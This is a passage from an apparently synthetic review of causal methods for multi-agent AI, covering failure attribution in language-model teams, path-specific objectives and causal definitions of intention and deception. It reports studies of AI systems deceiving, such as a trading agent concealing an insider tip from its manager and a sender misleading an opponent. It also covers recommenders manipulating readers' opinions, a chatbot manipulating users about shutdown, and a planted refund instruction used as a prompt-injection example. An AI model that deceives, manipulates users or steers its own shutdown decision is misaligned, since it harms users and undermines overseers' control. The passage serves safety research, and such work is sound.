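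The model predicts the next move by working through the graph one variable at a time. It also uses examples of reasoning that led to correct predictions about the same opponent.

In one test, each player picks a number, and the player closest to 80% of the group's average wins. Averaged over seven kinds of opponent, SOM won 53% of the time. K-level reasoning, in which the model reasons about what others believe about each other, won 45%. Chain of thought, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, won 35%, and a model with no such aids won 8%. In an auction where players bid for the water they need to survive, SOM lasted 7.8 rounds on average and K-level reasoning lasted 7.1.

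Cao and colleagues then added SOM's parts one at a time in the number game:

| Version | Prediction error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 43.0% | 0.04 |
| With arrows from observations to action | 30.4% | 0.19 |
| With intermediate variables | 27.1% | 0.51 |
| With rare variables removed | 26.9% | 0.54 |
| With examples of past reasoning | 25.3% | 0.61 |

The intermediate variables reduced prediction error by only 3.3 percentage points, yet the win rate rose from 0.19 to 0.51. Because the closest number wins, a small gain in accuracy can change the outcome of many rounds, but the graph may also have helped the model choose its own number.

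The graph and examples also helped weaker models. LLaMA-3-8B won 7% of games with chain of thought and 31% with a graph and examples that GPT-4o had built.

All of this work used GPT-4o or weaker models, which are old as of late 2026. A stronger model might need the graph less or draw a better one. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that their graphs describe patterns in observed behaviour, not verified causal mechanisms. SOM has no step in which the agent varies its own play to test an arrow in the graph.

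SOM also predicts only what the opponent will do, not how it would respond to each move the agent could make. In the number game and the auction, everyone moves at once, so the agent's current move cannot affect the others' moves and an ordinary prediction is enough. A robot deciding whether to block a corridor needs to predict what others would do if it blocked the corridor and what they would do if it didn't.

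### Variation matters more than the graph

Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, tested whether a learned model needs an explicit graph. They trained neural networks, not language models, on records of simulated teams. These records are confounded, like the log of the delivery robots' routes.

Their remedy is to make each agent in the demonstrations act at random with probability σ and otherwise follow its expert policy. A network then learns to predict the next state from the current state and everyone's actions. Some versions also weight the network's inputs using a causal graph that an algorithm found in the same data.

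Ghosh and colleagues tested the networks in three coordination tasks on adversarial behaviour far from the demonstrations. Prediction error fell as σ rose, by up to a factor of about 100 in a navigation task. Adding demonstrations with the same σ made little difference.

Across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate graphs made better predictions, but σ was a confounder because it improved both the graphs and the predictions. Among models with the same σ, a network without a graph did as well as one with a graph when the agents could see the full state. A graph helped when the agents could see only part of the state or when the layout changed. A corrupted graph was worse than no graph.

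This fits Jaques and colleagues' point that an agent must vary its actions to learn how it affects others. It also suggests how an agent could come to satisfy the 2025 theorem without being given a causal graph.

The random actions have drawbacks, though. To keep the guaranteed error the same, the number of demonstrations must grow in proportion to 1/σ^n for n agents. With σ at one half, ten agents need 256 times as many demonstrations as two. Too much randomness also made the models worse. Ghosh and colleagues advise against adding uniformly random actions outside simulation without a separate safety layer, because a real robot's mistakes can be expensive.

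Their model also learns what a team's joint actions do to the world, but not how the team members choose those actions, so to predict the effect of one agent's action, the user has to supply the other agents' current policies.

The language models that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained to shape their opponents learned to act on others' responses, but the researchers did not ask them to predict those responses. A direct test would have a model predict how another agent will respond to each action the model could take. The experimenter would then choose the action at random and compare the agent's response with the prediction.

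## Can one agent's effect on others be measured?

An experimenter who chooses robot A's action at random and records what robot B does next can measure A's immediate effect on B. It is harder to work out how much of a later outcome came through B. If A blocks a corridor and a delivery arrives late, the delay may come from the blockage itself, from the detour B took to avoid it, or from both.

### The part of an effect that passes through others

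Suppose agent A chooses 0 or 1, agent B sees the choice and copies it, and the outcome is Y = 2A + 3B. If A switches from 0 to 1, Y rises by 5, of which 2 comes directly from A and 3 comes through B. Neither the social influence reward nor MAGIC measures the effect through B.

An agent-specific effect is the part of an action's effect on an outcome that passes through a chosen agent or group. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, define it by comparing three versions of the same events, with the same luck in each:

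1. A takes the alternative action and everyone responds. Note what B does.
2. A takes its actual action. Note what everyone else does and how things turn out.
3. A takes its actual action, B does what it did in version 1, and everyone else does what they did in version 2.

The B-specific effect is the outcome in version 3 minus the outcome in version 2. In the example, suppose A actually chose 0. Version 3 then has A = 0 and B = 1, so Y is 3. The actual outcome was 0, so the B-specific effect is 3.

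The direct part is more complicated if the two actions reinforce each other. The second column below adds a term, 4AB, that is nonzero only when both agents choose 1.

| Effect of switching A from 0 to 1 | Y = 2A + 3B | Y = 2A + 3B + 4AB |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5 | 9 |
| Through B, with A kept at 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Direct, with B kept at 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Direct, with B already at 1 | 2 | 6 |

With the extra term, 3 and 2 no longer add up to the total. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove an identity that always holds:

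total effect = effect through all later agents − reverse state-specific effect

The reverse state-specific effect is the change in the outcome if A goes back to its original action while the other agents keep their new ones. Here it is 3 − 9 = −6, so the identity gives 3 − (−6) = 9. The identity counts the 4 joint points as part of the direct effect. This is a convention, since measuring the direct effect first would assign them to B.

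The definition matters most when agents act repeatedly. The main example in both papers is a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In each round, an AI system recommends a treatment, and a clinician accepts it or substitutes another. In an older approach, path-specific effects, the clinician sees an alternative recommendation, but the patient responds as if the recommendation had never changed. If the clinician ignores recommendations and looks only at the patient, the effect through the clinician is then always 0, because the patient's condition stays the same. This is wrong because a different treatment could have changed the patient's condition and therefore the clinician's later decisions. The three-version definition includes those decisions.

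### What the measurement assumes

Nobody can observe all three versions, because a patient goes through an illness only once. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that agent-specific effects are not identifiable if the outcome comes more than one step after the action. Experiments would not fix this, because they can measure how often clinicians respond in a certain way but not what this clinician would have done on this occasion.

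The effects become identifiable if the causal graph has no loops, each variable has its own independent noise, and each variable satisfies noise monotonicity. A variable satisfies noise monotonicity if its values can be ranked so that a higher noise term never produces a lower-ranked value, whatever values its causes take. In the job-market game, this last assumption means that the firm tosses one coin for all applicants, whereas Hammond and colleagues assume a separate coin for each kind of applicant.

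If a variable has three or more values, the ranking of those values also matters. Suppose an agent goes up or straight with equal probability in one position, and straight or down with equal probability in another. It was in the first position and went straight. In the second position, it would also have gone straight if the ranking is up, down, straight, but it would have gone down if the ranking is up, straight, down.

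Independent noise rules out hidden confounders. If B matched A only because both followed an unrecorded alert, an analyst would credit A with an effect of 3 through B, when the true effect is 0. Choosing A's action at random would reveal this mistake.

It would not expose a confounder that links B's action to the outcome. For example, a clinician may notice signs of deterioration that are missing from the record and override the AI mostly for the sickest patients. The overrides would then look harmful even if they helped. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest calculating bounds when the assumptions fail, although the parts may then not add up to the total.

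### Simulated patients and robots

Triantafyllou and colleagues first tested the measure in a simulation whose true causal model they knew. Six agents moved across a network and tried to end up evenly spread. The estimates were still fairly good when the assumed probability of each agent moving at random was off by up to 0.05. The wrong ranking of moves could cause large errors, though reversing the correct ranking caused relatively small ones.

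They then simulated sepsis treatments that failed and looked for single actions that would have made success at least 80% likely. Even when the clinician highly trusted the AI, close to 40% of such actions by the AI had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In those cases, a different recommendation would have helped largely because of how the clinician would have responded.

In one simulated case from the later paper, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation at step 10 and the treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Of that 0.82, about 0.446 comes through the patient's condition and 0.374 through later decisions by the clinician and the AI.

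The 0.374 is hard to divide between the two because their separate effects need not add up to their joint effect. Across 8,728 simulated actions, the gap was as large as 95%. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, which is the average change an agent makes to the result when agents are added to a group one at a time, taken over every possible order. In this case, 26.5% of the total effect passes through the AI's later responses. They suggest that the clinician might be to blame for only the other 73.5%, if the clinician could not be expected to foresee how the AI would respond.

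This division can assign zero credit to an agent that passes an effect on only through other agents' actions. In another test, a language model told two simulated robots which objects to collect and where to take them. When the researchers forced one robot to pick up the wrong object, the model responded with a new delivery instruction. Its share of the effect was still 0, because its instructions affected the outcome only through the robot's actions, and the robot received all the credit for those.

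### When two agents each suffice for a harm

Suppose the side route jams if at least one robot enters it, and robots A and B both enter. If A had stayed out, B would still have jammed the route, so A's total effect is 0. B's total effect is 0 for the same reason, even though the robots clearly caused the jam.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation was built to handle such cases. It concerns the causes of a particular event, such as this jam, and not of jams in general. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, use a modified version of the definition, in which a set of facts X is an actual cause of an outcome if:

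- X and the outcome both occurred
- some change to X would have prevented the outcome, possibly with certain other variables held at their actual values
- no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions

Changing only A's choice or only B's would not have prevented the jam, but changing both would have. The actual cause is therefore the pair of choices, and each choice is part of it. A Shapley division would give each robot half.

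Now suppose B is a backup that enters only if A does not. A enters, B stays out, and the route jams. A's total effect is again 0, because without A, B would have entered and jammed the route instead. But the definition allows us to keep B out, as it actually was. The route would then have stayed clear without A, so A's choice is a cause on its own.

Kerkhove and colleagues connect this definition to strategies. They turn a causal model into a causal concurrent game structure, a map of the states agents can reach through their moves. Each agent's variable becomes a player, the variable's possible values become its moves, and the players move in the order given by the causal graph. Making a move is equivalent to intervening on the corresponding variable.

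Their main result is that a group's choices caused an outcome if and only if the group had a strategy for preventing it, provided the other agents act as the causal model prescribes. When both robots enter regardless, neither could have kept the route clear alone, but together they could have. In the backup case, A has no strategy that prevents the jam if B follows its rule, so we again have to hold B to its actual choice.

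In their example, a car approaches an obstacle while its driver is distracted. A detector signals the obstacle, the driving assistant brakes, and the car avoids a collision. If either the detector or the assistant had acted differently, the car would have crashed, so each is a cause of the safe outcome by itself. An event can therefore have several complete causes, and naming a single cause requires a further rule for choosing among them.

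The result links two common ideas of responsibility, having caused a harm and having been able to prevent it. The framework contains no utilities, so the result covers what agents could have done but not what they had reason to do. It also requires a full deterministic model of the situation, which nobody has for a team of language models.

### Finding the step that made a team fail

Developers can often rerun a team of language models, though, whereas doctors cannot rerun a patient's treatment. A team might consist of a coordinator, a web searcher and a programmer, and a failed task can leave a record of more than a hundred steps. Failure attribution means finding which agent and which step made the team fail.

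*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test, a benchmark called Who&When. According to *FALAT* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Of these runs, 126 come from automatically assembled teams and average 8.7 steps, while the other 58 come from a hand-built system and average 51.6 steps.

The goal is to find the decisive error, which *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines as the earliest step whose correction turns failure into success. To test a step, one keeps everything before it, replaces it with the ideal action, and lets the agents continue under the same policies. If two errors are each enough to ruin the task, there is no decisive error, because correcting either one leaves the other in place.

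The definition describes an intervention, but the labels in Who&When come from experts who read the records and agreed on an answer. A high score on the benchmark therefore means agreement with expert opinion about causes. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) cites the labels' reliance on expert judgment as a reason to have a model judge the effect of a correction instead of rerunning the team.

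### Resample a step, rerun and compare

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, tests causes by rerunning the agent. The basic procedure is:

1. Record the run, including the exact instructions, tools and message history that the agent had at each step.
2. Pick a step, keep everything before it, and have the same model choose again from the same position.
3. Let the run continue to the end, with every later decision made afresh.
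4. Repeat many times, and compare how often the bad outcome occurs with what happened in the original run.
5. Do the same for every step, with a confidence interval for each effect.

In Shah's example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a planted instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Suppose the agent decides to refund 40% of the time, and the last two steps follow automatically. Resampling the decision cuts the refund rate from 100% to 40%. Resampling the lookup does too, because the agent has to make the decision again. Resampling either of the last two steps leaves the rate at 100%.

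The size of the effect therefore cannot distinguish the lookup from the decision. Shah calls the latest step with a detectable effect the point of commitment. Here, that step is the decision.

This rule can give a different answer from the Who&When definition, which selects the earliest step. Suppose a programmer makes an error that a reviewer catches half the time, and this time the reviewer misses it. The programmer is at fault under the Who&When definition, but the reviewer is at fault under Shah's rule.

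Resampling also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, since each rerun repeats it. For such cases, Causal Agent Replay lets a developer force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the message history or swap the model.

Interacting causes need a separate calculation. Suppose a run contains two mistakes, and retrying either step has a 0.3 probability of going wrong. The table shows how much the probability of harm falls.

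| Measure | Harm requires both mistakes | Either mistake is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the first step, and so the second too | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Resample only the second step | 0.70 | 0 |
| Shapley share of each step | 0.455 | 0.245 |

In the first column, the two effects from resampling add up to 1.61, although the harm can fall by only 0.91. In the second column, the later mistake seems irrelevant. The Shapley value divides the total fairly in both cases. Shah ran the first case on a synthetic model and estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45, close to the exact figure.

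Shah validated the method only on synthetic models with known causes, so it has no Who&When score to compare with other methods. Reruns are also noisy because hosted models can give different answers to the same input, even on their most deterministic setting. Shah therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the original actions. A local model replays exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed. If another model scores the outcomes, its errors add more noise.

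Reducing this noise takes many reruns. Even with 20 reruns of a step, an estimate near 50% is uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way. Rerunning every step of a typical hand-built run in Who&When 20 times would take more than 1,000 partial reruns, and estimating Shapley values would take even more.

Some runs cannot be replayed. In *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) rank reruns as the strongest evidence of what a step contributed, but point out that hidden state, irreversible actions and changes in outside services limit them. Shah's demonstrations use mock tools for this reason, since rerunning an agent with real tools could repeat actions such as sending a refund.

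### Asking a model to judge

Most methods avoid these problems by having a model read the record. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to imitating an intervention. A model first lists suspicious steps, draws a graph of which steps depended on which, and picks a likely cause of the failure. It then corrects the record up to a given step, leaves the rest unchanged, and predicts the final answer. A step's score is how much closer the prediction comes to the right answer when the corrections extend to that step.

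DCFA calls its approach "causal-inspired", which is fair because no agent acts on the corrected record. The score also depends on the order in which errors are corrected. If either of two errors is enough to make the task fail, correcting the first changes nothing and correcting the second fixes the failure, so the second gets all the credit. If the task fails only when both errors are present, the first one corrected gets all the credit. The Shapley value avoids this dependence by averaging over orders.

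On average across six language models, DCFA found the exact step in 44.8% of runs by the automatically assembled teams and 20.7% of the longer runs by the hand-built system. The best earlier method in the comparison found it in 32.3% and 16.7%.

That lead disappeared in a later comparison using newer models. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reran ten methods under the same set-up in *CoLFA*. With GLM-5.3-Flash, DCFA found the exact step in 36.4% of all 184 runs and used about 141,000 tokens per run. A2P, which analyses the whole record in a single pass, found it in 40.8% of runs with 8,400 tokens. Their own method, which selects the steps that led to the final result and shows how content passed between them, found it in 46.7% with 7,100.

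*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure for the full benchmark, 52.7%. Its method has a language model trace how the errors from each suspicious step spread, then judge whether correcting that step would have made the run succeed. With two other language models, the method scored 48.9% and 50.0%.

Naming the right agent is easier than finding the right step, because an agent usually acts many times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore treats agent accuracy as the coarser measure. In one of Luo and colleagues' tests on the hand-built system, a model that read the whole record named the right agent 60% of the time and the right step 3% of the time.

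Accuracy also falls as records get longer. On LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps, Luo and colleagues found the exact step in at most 23.6% of cases when they had no access to the right answers.

A diagnosis can still be useful without proof that it is causal. When Deng and colleagues gave their diagnoses to a system that writes reusable instructions for agents, accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. This is only indirect evidence that the diagnoses identify causes. The direct test is to correct the step that a method identifies as the cause and rerun the team. Luo and colleagues leave this test to future work.

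### Errors planted on purpose

A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, has labels based on real interventions. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the case only if the run then failed. The inserted error is therefore known to be the cause, at least in the sense that the run succeeded without it.

Methods score much higher on these planted errors than on failures that arose naturally. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small classifier on labelled failures to rank the steps of a run. It found the exact step in 90.9% of Who&When Pro's text runs. When they trained and tested it on TraceElephant, a benchmark of natural failures, it found the exact step in 27.1% of runs.

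Part of the gap may come from length, since the planted-error runs average about 6 steps and the natural ones about 27. The classifier also seems to rely on superficial signs of planted errors. It still found 86.8% of these errors when Duan and colleagues masked the content words, so it can hardly have depended on understanding the mistakes. It found 49.0% on agent systems it had not seen in training, no better than always choosing the last step.

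### Which methods intervene

Several other methods do rerun the agents. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step with an alternative, reruns what follows, and checks whether the failed run now succeeds. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes DoVer, which tests a suspected cause by editing the run at that point and continuing from there. According to Liu and Li, C3 keeps the history before one agent's decision unchanged and samples alternative messages from that agent alone.

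| Method | What it changes | How it determines what would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Agent Replay | Resamples a step from the same model | Reruns the agent |
| CausalFlow | Replaces a step with an alternative | Reruns the agent |
| DoVer | Edits the run at a suspected error | Reruns the agents |
| C3 | Samples alternative messages from one agent | Compares the resulting outcomes |
| DCFA | Corrects the written record | Asks a model to predict the result |
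| DeFA | Nothing | Asks a model whether a correction would have helped |
| CoLFA | Nothing | Asks a model to judge selected evidence |
| RecordRoute | Nothing | Does not consider it; ranks steps by their text |

Reruns could also measure the effect that passes through one agent. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* uses a method called Turn Surgery, which changes one of a model's replies and then replays the user's later messages unchanged. This leaves out any effect that passes through the user, whereas Causal Agent Replay includes the effects of all the agent's later decisions.

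To measure a B-specific effect in a team, a developer could change A's step, let the team continue, and save B's messages. The developer would then insert those messages into a run where A's step is unchanged and the other agents repeat their original actions. Random events would have to turn out the same way in both runs, which Shah notes is hard to arrange once the conversations have diverged.

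## Can an agent's incentive to influence others be removed?

Rerunning a team of agents reveals one agent's effect on another after it has occurred. Designers would often rather the agent had no incentive to seek that effect. For example, a news recommender may earn more clicks by making its readers angrier, but its developer may want the clicks without the anger.

Suppose the recommender chooses between two feeds. A polarising feed earns 5 clicks immediately and another 4 later, because it shifts readers' opinions in a way that makes them click more on everything. A neutral feed earns 6 clicks and doesn't change readers' opinions. A recommender that maximises total clicks picks the polarising feed, which earns 9 clicks compared with 6 for the neutral one.

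### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use influence diagrams to look for such incentives before anyone trains the agent. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its influence on X makes a difference to its utility. To check, take an optimal policy, give X the value it would have had under some other decision d, and leave everything else as it was. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy:

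E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

For a given set of observations, the optimal choice in the example is the polarising feed, which earns an average of 9 clicks. If readers saw that feed but kept the opinions they would have had under the neutral one, it would earn an average of 5. Because these averages differ, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinions.

A response incentive concerns influence in the other direction, from the world to the agent. A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on the variable would change the agent's decision. Designers want an agent to respond to its off switch, but not to an applicant's race. In one of the paper's examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from the school they attended. Race affects which school people attend, so every optimal predictor responds to race without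 observing it. Hiding the school from the predictor removes the response incentive on race.

The graph test for a control incentive is simple. A diagram allows one on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the agent's utility. Here, the path is:

feed → opinions → clicks

Everitt and colleagues prove that if there is no such path, there is no incentive, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. If there is a path, some probabilities and payoffs produce the incentive, but the actual ones may not.

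The test also can't measure how strong an incentive is. If shifted opinions brought in only half a click, the recommender would still have the incentive, but it would choose the neutral feed because that feed would get 6 clicks and the other 5.5. Carey (2024) adds in the doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it.

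The guarantee depends on the diagram being right. Everitt and colleagues argue that developers often know which arrows to draw because the arrows follow from their own design choices. Developers do know what the recommender observes and what it is rewarded for, but whether a feed changes opinions depends on its readers. If a developer wrongly leaves out the arrow from the feed to readers' opinions, the guarantee can't be relied on.

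### Taking one path out of the objective

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes giving the agent a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects that travel along permitted paths. The designer picks a default action and works out how the protected variable would develop under it. The agent's score for any action is then the utility that action would bring if the protected variable had developed that way.

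Suppose the default is the neutral feed. The polarising feed no longer gets credit for the clicks that come from shifted opinions:

| Feed | Clicks at once | Clicks from shifted opinions | Full objective | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarising | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Neutral | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The neutral feed now scores higher, 6 to 5. No path through opinions contributes to the new objective, so by the graph test, the agent has no control incentive on them.

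An agent with a path-specific objective can still respond to the protected variable. In a small test environment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing in it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way, because its score is calculated as if the person stayed put. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way.

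Designers have to decide in advance which variables to protect. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the method for "delicate" variables, which are both hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately. Political opinions are an example, since few people would trust a company to decide which opinions its software should reward. If a developer protects readers' opinions but overlooks their sleep, the recommender still has an incentive to keep them up at night. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what to protect is a complicated ethical decision, and that it is often unclear how to divide the world into variables.

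The result also depends on the default course the designer assumes for readers' opinions. Suppose polarised readers clicked more, but only on polarising posts, and the designer assumed that opinions would polarise anyway. The polarising feed would then score higher again, 9 to 6. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to derive the default course from a policy the designer trusts. If that is impractical, they suggest using a simple rule for how the variable usually changes, or holding it at its current value.

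The score is also hard to estimate, for the same reason as an agent-specific effect. It combines the feed that readers saw with the opinions they would have had after seeing a different one. Farquhar and colleagues note that a simulation can still compute it. Carey points to work from 2022 that, under further assumptions, infers readers' undisturbed preferences from gradual changes in their behaviour.

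### Causing the effect without wanting it

An agent may shift opinions even if it gains nothing by doing so. Suppose the polarising feed got 7 immediate clicks instead of 5. The agent would then choose it under the path-specific objective as well, by 7 clicks to 6, and readers' opinions would shift as a side effect.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore add that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the protected variable is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They tested path-specific objectives on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. The objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, and they did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users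 the same topics more often.

Stability is hard to prove. One bad side effect shows that a variable is unstable, but no number of harmless ones proves the opposite.

Carey's thesis defines an impact incentive to cover side effects. An agent has one if every optimal policy moves a variable more than a set distance from where a baseline policy would leave it. This is possible in any graph where the decision can affect both the variable and the utility, even if the variable does not affect the utility. The usual remedy is an impact measure, a penalty for moving the variable. In the original example, a penalty of more than 3 clicks for shifting opinions would lead the agent to choose the neutral feed.

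However, the penalty makes opinions affect the agent's score directly, so the agent again has a control incentive on them, this time to keep them from changing. If readers began changing their minds because of something they read elsewhere, the recommender would have an incentive to stop them. Carey suggests using an impact measure when designers want the agent to resist change from any source, and a path-specific objective when they object only to deliberate manipulation.

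### Intention and deception

Calling manipulation deliberate requires a definition of intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a causal definition. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be at least as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed. If an agent acts for several reasons, the same test applies to a set of outcomes guaranteed together, and each must be needed to make the other action at least as good.

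In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would not start the fire, so he intends to collect it. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction is a side effect, even if he foresaw it. By the same test, the recommender intends to shift opinions. If opinions were certain to shift anyway, the neutral feed would earn 6 + 4 = 10 clicks, which is more than 9, so the recommender would choose it.

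Ward and colleagues prove that the graph test for intention is the same as the one for a control incentive. But intention concerns the agent's reasons for the policy it actually chose, judged by its own model of the world. If the polarising feed earned only 5.5 clicks in total, the recommender would have a control incentive on opinions but would not intend to shift them, because it would choose the neutral feed.

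Deception builds on intention. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition that Ward and others had developed for causal games. S deceives T about a claim if three things hold:

- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T believes the claim, and it is false.
- S does not believe the claim.

Here, an agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false.

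In their first game, an army, S, is strong with probability 0.9. S knows its strength and either defends or retreats. T sees the move and wants to attack only a weak army. S gets 2 if it is not attacked, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. In equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only an army that retreats. A weak S that defends therefore deceives T. It wants T to hold back, since if T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat and get 3 instead of 2.

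Sahbane and colleagues then trained S with a path-specific objective that ignored S's effect on T's decision. S learned to retreat when weak, so it no longer deceived T. The game's payoffs imply that this change lowers S's average score only from 2.9 to 2.8.

In the second game, S knows a number that T has to guess. S usually benefits if T guesses correctly, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong guess. S can earn points only by influencing T, so when this remedy removed that path, S had no reason to report anything useful and learned nothing. A path-specific objective that protects another agent's decisions rules out teaching, warning and coordinating with that agent as well as deceiving it.

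Sahbane and colleagues' alternative is a shield, which checks each policy for deception before the agent can adopt it. With the shield, S learned to report the number truthfully every time. But the shield needs a safe policy to start from and a complete model of the game, and it tests every possible situation. That is feasible in games this small, with one round and an opponent whose policy never changes.

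### Tests on language models

Nobody can read a language model's beliefs and utilities off a diagram, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, which checks whether the agent changes its behaviour when the outcome is guaranteed. If it does, the outcome was part of its reason for acting. They prove that the test agrees with their main definition for an agent that adapts optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains from the change.

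Researchers demonstrated the test on GPT-4. A user who suspected a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin. According to the test, this change meant that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. In another case, the researchers told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It gave hints until the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead.

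The test went wrong in a third case, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user said they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was, or led it to prioritise being harmless over being helpful.

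The "guarantee" was a sentence in the prompt, which is a problem because an extra sentence can change how the model interprets the whole situation, whereas an engineer who steers a robot changes only its route. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly notes that context easily changes a model's apparent beliefs, and that models often treat a description of a situation as a cue to play a role.

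*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports more controlled tests on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The tests measured how strongly a model favoured each answer before it produced one, which matters because models usually pick their words partly at random. In one test, about one in five answers was false under the settings where a false answer was possible, and a false answer could appear even when the model favoured the true one. A single false statement, or a single changed reply of the kind Ward and colleagues report, is therefore weak evidence about what a model was aiming at.

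In the main scenario, a trading system acts on an illegal tip and then has to say whether it had inside information. Shkolnikov varied whether Amy, the manager who would read the answer, already knew about the tip. This is close to the test of intention, but it makes the outcome impossible instead of guaranteeing it, because the system cannot hide from Amy what she already knows. The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when Amy did not know.

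The chance to mislead affected what the models preferred, but the size of the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. The effect was 59 and 25 points when the question was phrased positively, and 8 and 1 points when it was phrased negatively.

### Agents that don't pursue the utility in the diagram

Shkolnikov also told the models that the trading system's objective was to maximise returns. This made them more inclined to conceal the tip, even when concealment would forfeit the gains. The result is exploratory, because checks did not adequately confirm that the models had understood the payoffs. But an influence diagram with "returns" as the utility would have predicted less concealment when concealing the tip meant losing the gains.

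Ward and colleagues discuss CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. A diagram with the coin as the agent's utility would correctly describe the training reward but not the goal the agent had learned. Path-specific objectives have the same problem. They remove an incentive from the training objective, but the trained agent may have learned a different goal.

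Even a correct description of the training can leave the diagram ambiguous. In Carey's example, Q-learning, a program learns to estimate the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram shows an agent that maximises reward over two steps, the agent has a control incentive on the state it will face next, but if it shows an agent that maximises the estimate, the agent has no such incentive and its effect on the next state is a side effect. Both diagrams describe the same program, which will shape its future in the same way. A diagram that shows no incentive is therefore reassuring only if the developer has drawn the agent's boundary in the right place.

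In the thesis, Carey judges these methods successful at making safety problems precise but only partly successful at producing safer systems, with few practical experiments so far. A developer who wants to stop a recommender from manipulating people needs either the recommender's own causal model of manipulation or data on how preferences develop without it. The data can be expensive. The theorem by Richens and Everitt suggests that very adaptable agents must have learned a causal model, but that model may be spread across millions of weights and inaccessible to designers. The redesigned system may also perform worse. Carey recommends that future work start from a particular safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help.

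### The off switch

In the shutdown problem, a designer wants the agent to respond to a human's instruction to stop, but not to influence whether the human gives it.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, illustrate this with a chatbot that might keep someone talking. The user is equally likely to benefit from the conversation (worth 1) or be harmed by it (worth −1), and ending it is worth 0. The user knows which is the case and gives the right instruction, unless the chatbot manipulates them into giving the wrong one. The chatbot can then obey or do the opposite. The table gives the value to the user:

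| Chatbot's policy | Conversation is good | Conversation is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't manipulate, obey | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Manipulate, obey | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Manipulate, do the opposite | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Obedience alone is not enough, as the second row shows. Carey and Everitt prove that a system does no harm on average if three conditions hold:

- The system is obedient, so it shuts down whenever the human tells it to, including in cases where the human normally wouldn't.
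- The human is vigilant, and asks for shutdown whenever, on the information available to them, letting the system continue would be worse.
- The system is cautious, meaning that shutting it down would do no harm on average.

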